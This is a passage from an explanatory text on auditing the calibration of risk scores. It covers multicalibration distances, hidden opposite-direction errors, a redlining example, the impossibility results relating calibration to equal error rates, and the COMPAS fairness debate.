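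The distance to calibration for a single population doesn't jump in this way. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that if the scores change by ε on average, the distance changes by at most ε. Derhake and colleagues prove the same for changes in the true probabilities.

Even so, Qiao proves that finding the exact distance is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always find it unless P = NP. To estimate the distance accurately from a sample, an auditor needs a number of cases that grows at least with the square root of the number of distinct cases that could occur. About 1/ε³ cases are enough to avoid overestimating the distance by more than ε, but the estimate may still be much too low.

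Derhake and colleagues propose two replacements for the distance to multicalibration. The first smooths out the jump by taking the largest distance that a tiny change in the true probabilities could cause, then letting the size of that change shrink to zero. When southern men's chance is exactly 0.20, the smoothed distance is 0.30 instead of 0.

The second replacement adds every intersection of the listed groups to the list, then measures the distance to multicalibration for the longer list. Northern women now count as a group, so a score of 0.5 no longer passes, and the distance is again 0.30. The two replacements always give the same value if every case belongs to at least one listed group.

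To calculate this common value, the auditor splits the population into non-overlapping pieces according to which listed groups each person belongs to. The auditor then multiplies each piece's share of the population by its distance to calibration and adds up the results. This works for a few groups, but 20 overlapping groups can create about a million pieces. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to distinguish a distance of 0 from one of 0.5 grows exponentially with the number of groups.

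The guarantee is also loose when there are few pieces. With four pieces and an estimate of 0.01, it ensures only that the true distance is below about 0.8, however large the sample. The result is more useful as a reason to list intersections than as a number to report.

### A different list can change the result

For the lender, adding the four intersections to the list of groups would raise maxECE from 0.02 to 0.30. But no list can rule out every failure. Hansen and colleagues point out that for nearly any imperfect predictor, one can construct a group on which it fails, such as the cases it gets wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 people a score of 0.3 and 30 of them have the outcome, those 30 form a group with a subgroup ECE of 0.70.

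A low maximum subgroup ECE is evidence of good calibration for the listed groups and no others. Miscalibration in a group matters only if the auditor could have defined that group in advance.

### Equal errors in opposite directions

Low scores can also conceal errors within the listed groups, because all three metrics report absolute values. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a score of at least 0.60. Groups C and D have 500 applicants each and the same true chances of repaying, but the model's scores are 2 percentage points too low for C and 2 points too high for D:

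| Group | Applicants | True chance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 250 | 0.61 | 0.59 | Reject |
| C | 250 | 0.59 | 0.57 | Reject |
| D | 250 | 0.61 | 0.63 | Approve |
| D | 250 | 0.59 | 0.61 | Approve |

Groups C and D each have a subgroup ECE of 0.02. The overall ECE, computed with ten equal-width bins, is also 0.02, and the multicalibration error is 0.01. Yet the lender's scores lead it to approve everyone in D and nobody in C, when correct scores would lead it to approve half of each group.

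The example is extreme because everyone is close to the cutoff. An equally large error at scores around 0.2 would not have changed any decision. Each wrong decision costs the lender little, since the applicant's true chance is within 0.01 of 0.60, but an applicant in C who should have been approved gets no loan.

The remedy is to report the cell residuals with their signs, particularly in the bins near a cutoff. Here the residuals are +0.01 for C and −0.01 for D, so the auditor can see which group the model disadvantages.

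*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a real case of this kind in data from Broward County. Fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. If judges applied one cutoff to everyone, they would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. For this reason, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women.

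COMPAS scores are ranks from one to ten, so an auditor can't subtract them from an outcome rate. The auditor can still compare the groups' outcome rates at each score, as Elzayn and Goldin do.

### Calibrated scores that leave out information

Scores can be perfectly calibrated in every listed group and still put one group at a disadvantage. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that wants to deny loans to Black applicants. It bases its scores on zip codes alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same zip code repay at the same rate, the scores are calibrated for both races. The strategy resembles *redlining*, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people from certain neighbourhoods.

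To see how this works, suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants live in two zip codes. The bank could use their credit histories to separate strong applicants, 90% of whom repay, from weak ones, 40% of whom do. In each zip code, the share of strong applicants is the same for both races:

| Zip code | White applicants | Black applicants | Strong applicants | Overall repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
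| First | 800 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| Second | 200 | 800 | 40% | 60% |

The bank gives everyone in the first zip code a score of 0.8 and everyone in the second a score of 0.6. Within each race, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay, and 60% of those with a score of 0.6 do. If the auditor lists the two races as the groups to check, all three metrics are zero.

With a cutoff of 0.7, the bank approves 800 white applicants and 200 Black applicants. If it also used credit histories, it would approve only the strong applicants, 720 white and 480 Black. The zip-code scores lead it to reject two-thirds of the strong Black applicants but only a ninth of the strong white ones. The bank also loses money, because it turns away 400 strong applicants and lends to 200 weak ones.

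An audit could detect this only if the auditor had the information that the bank ignored. A group containing all the strong applicants would have a subgroup ECE of about 0.17. But if the auditor's file contains only race, zip code, score and outcome, the auditor can't separate the strong applicants from the weak ones.

Corbett-Davies and Goel note that inexperienced developers can produce the same result by leaving useful predictors out of a model. Who gains depends on whether the group's average is above or below the cutoff. If an average member of a group would not qualify for a loan, giving everyone in the group a score near the average excludes its strongest applicants. If the average white defendant is low-risk, giving all white defendants a score near the average would protect the high-risk ones from detention.

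### The conflict with equal error rates

Some people consider a model unfair if its mistakes fall more heavily on one group, even if its scores are calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues formalise this concern with two *balance conditions*. People with label 1 should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people with label 0. They prove that a model can satisfy both conditions and calibration within groups in only two cases:

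- The model predicts every outcome perfectly.
- The two groups have the same *base rate*, meaning the same share of people with label 1.

The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, s₀ the average score of its members with label 0, and s₁ the average score of those with label 1. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

p = (1 − p) × s₀ + p × s₁

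This rearranges to p × (1 + s₀ − s₁) = s₀. If two groups have the same s₀ and s₁ but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only if 1 + s₀ − s₁ = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so s₀ must be 0 and s₁ must be 1, which is perfect prediction.

Requiring the conditions to hold only approximately doesn't help either. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

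Chouldechova proves a related result for decisions made with a cutoff. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people with label 0 whom the model classifies as high-risk, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people with label 1 whom it classifies as low-risk. *Predictive parity* requires that the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of high-risk people who have label 1, be the same in both groups. These quantities always satisfy

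FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In her data, the reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.04 and 0.64. If the two groups had the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Calibration and predictive parity are different conditions, so this result does not rule out every combination of calibrated scores and equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that some calibrated scores do give equal error rates with the same cutoff for both groups, and it characterises when this is possible. For example, take two groups of 800 people and a cutoff of 0.4:

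| Group | Base rate | Above the cutoff | Below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 400 people with a score of 0.75 | 400 people with a score of 0.25 |
| Second | 25% | 300 people with a score of 0.50 | 500 people with a score of 0.10 |

If the scores are calibrated, both error rates are 25% in both groups. The model classifies 100 of the 400 people with label 0 as high-risk in the first group, and 150 of 600 in the second. Predictive parity fails because 75% of the people classified as high-risk in the first group have label 1, compared with 50% in the second. The average scores also violate the balance conditions, as the theorem implies.

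### Is calibration the condition that matters?

Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one condition over another. They consider calibration crucial for a risk tool but think it may still be important to know when the tool violates the balance conditions.

Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. Suppose a court sentences high-risk defendants to 12 months more than low-risk ones. ProPublica reported that COMPAS classified as high-risk 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23.5% of white defendants who did not. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would then serve an average of about 2.6 months more than white defendants ((0.449 − 0.235) × 12).

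Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, replies that a difference in false positive rates is not evidence of unfairness, because the rate depends on the share of a group that has the outcome as well as on how the tool treats people. To equalise the rates, a court using COMPAS would have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk. If a high score instead led to a cash payment, equal rates would require Black defendants to score higher than white defendants to receive it. Long argues that calibration, by contrast, is necessary for a fair procedure once the decision-maker has set an appropriate cutoff.

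Corbett-Davies and Goel also criticise equal false positive rates, because a developer can achieve them by making predictions worse. In the Broward County data, they averaged the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants until Black and white defendants had equal false positive rates. This lowered the AUROC for Black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance, and the Black defendants who would still be detained were no longer the riskiest.

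The philosopher Brian Hedden supports this side of the debate with a coin example. Suppose everyone carries a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor reads the mark. One room has 80 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 20 whose coins have a 25% chance, and a second room has these numbers reversed. If the predictor predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%, its false positive rate is about 57% in the first room and 8% in the second. Yet it treats everyone alike, and no predictor could be more accurate.

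A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that criteria such as equal error rates aren't necessary for every system. But it argues that his example doesn't carry over to most systems in use today, and that some of these criteria might still be necessary for them. One difference is that a real model has to estimate each person's chance from incomplete data, and the data may be better for one group than another.

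Long argues that calibration is necessary for fairness, not that it is enough, and the redlining bank shows why it isn't enough. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible from all the available data, then applying the same cutoff to people with the same risk. Such scores will usually be calibrated, but Corbett-Davies and Goel don't treat that as the goal and call it "largely incidental".

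Both sides of the COMPAS debate also rely on rearrest as the outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor drug crimes. Part of the gap in rearrest rates may therefore reflect policing. A tool could be perfectly calibrated for rearrest and still overstate how often Black defendants commit new crimes.
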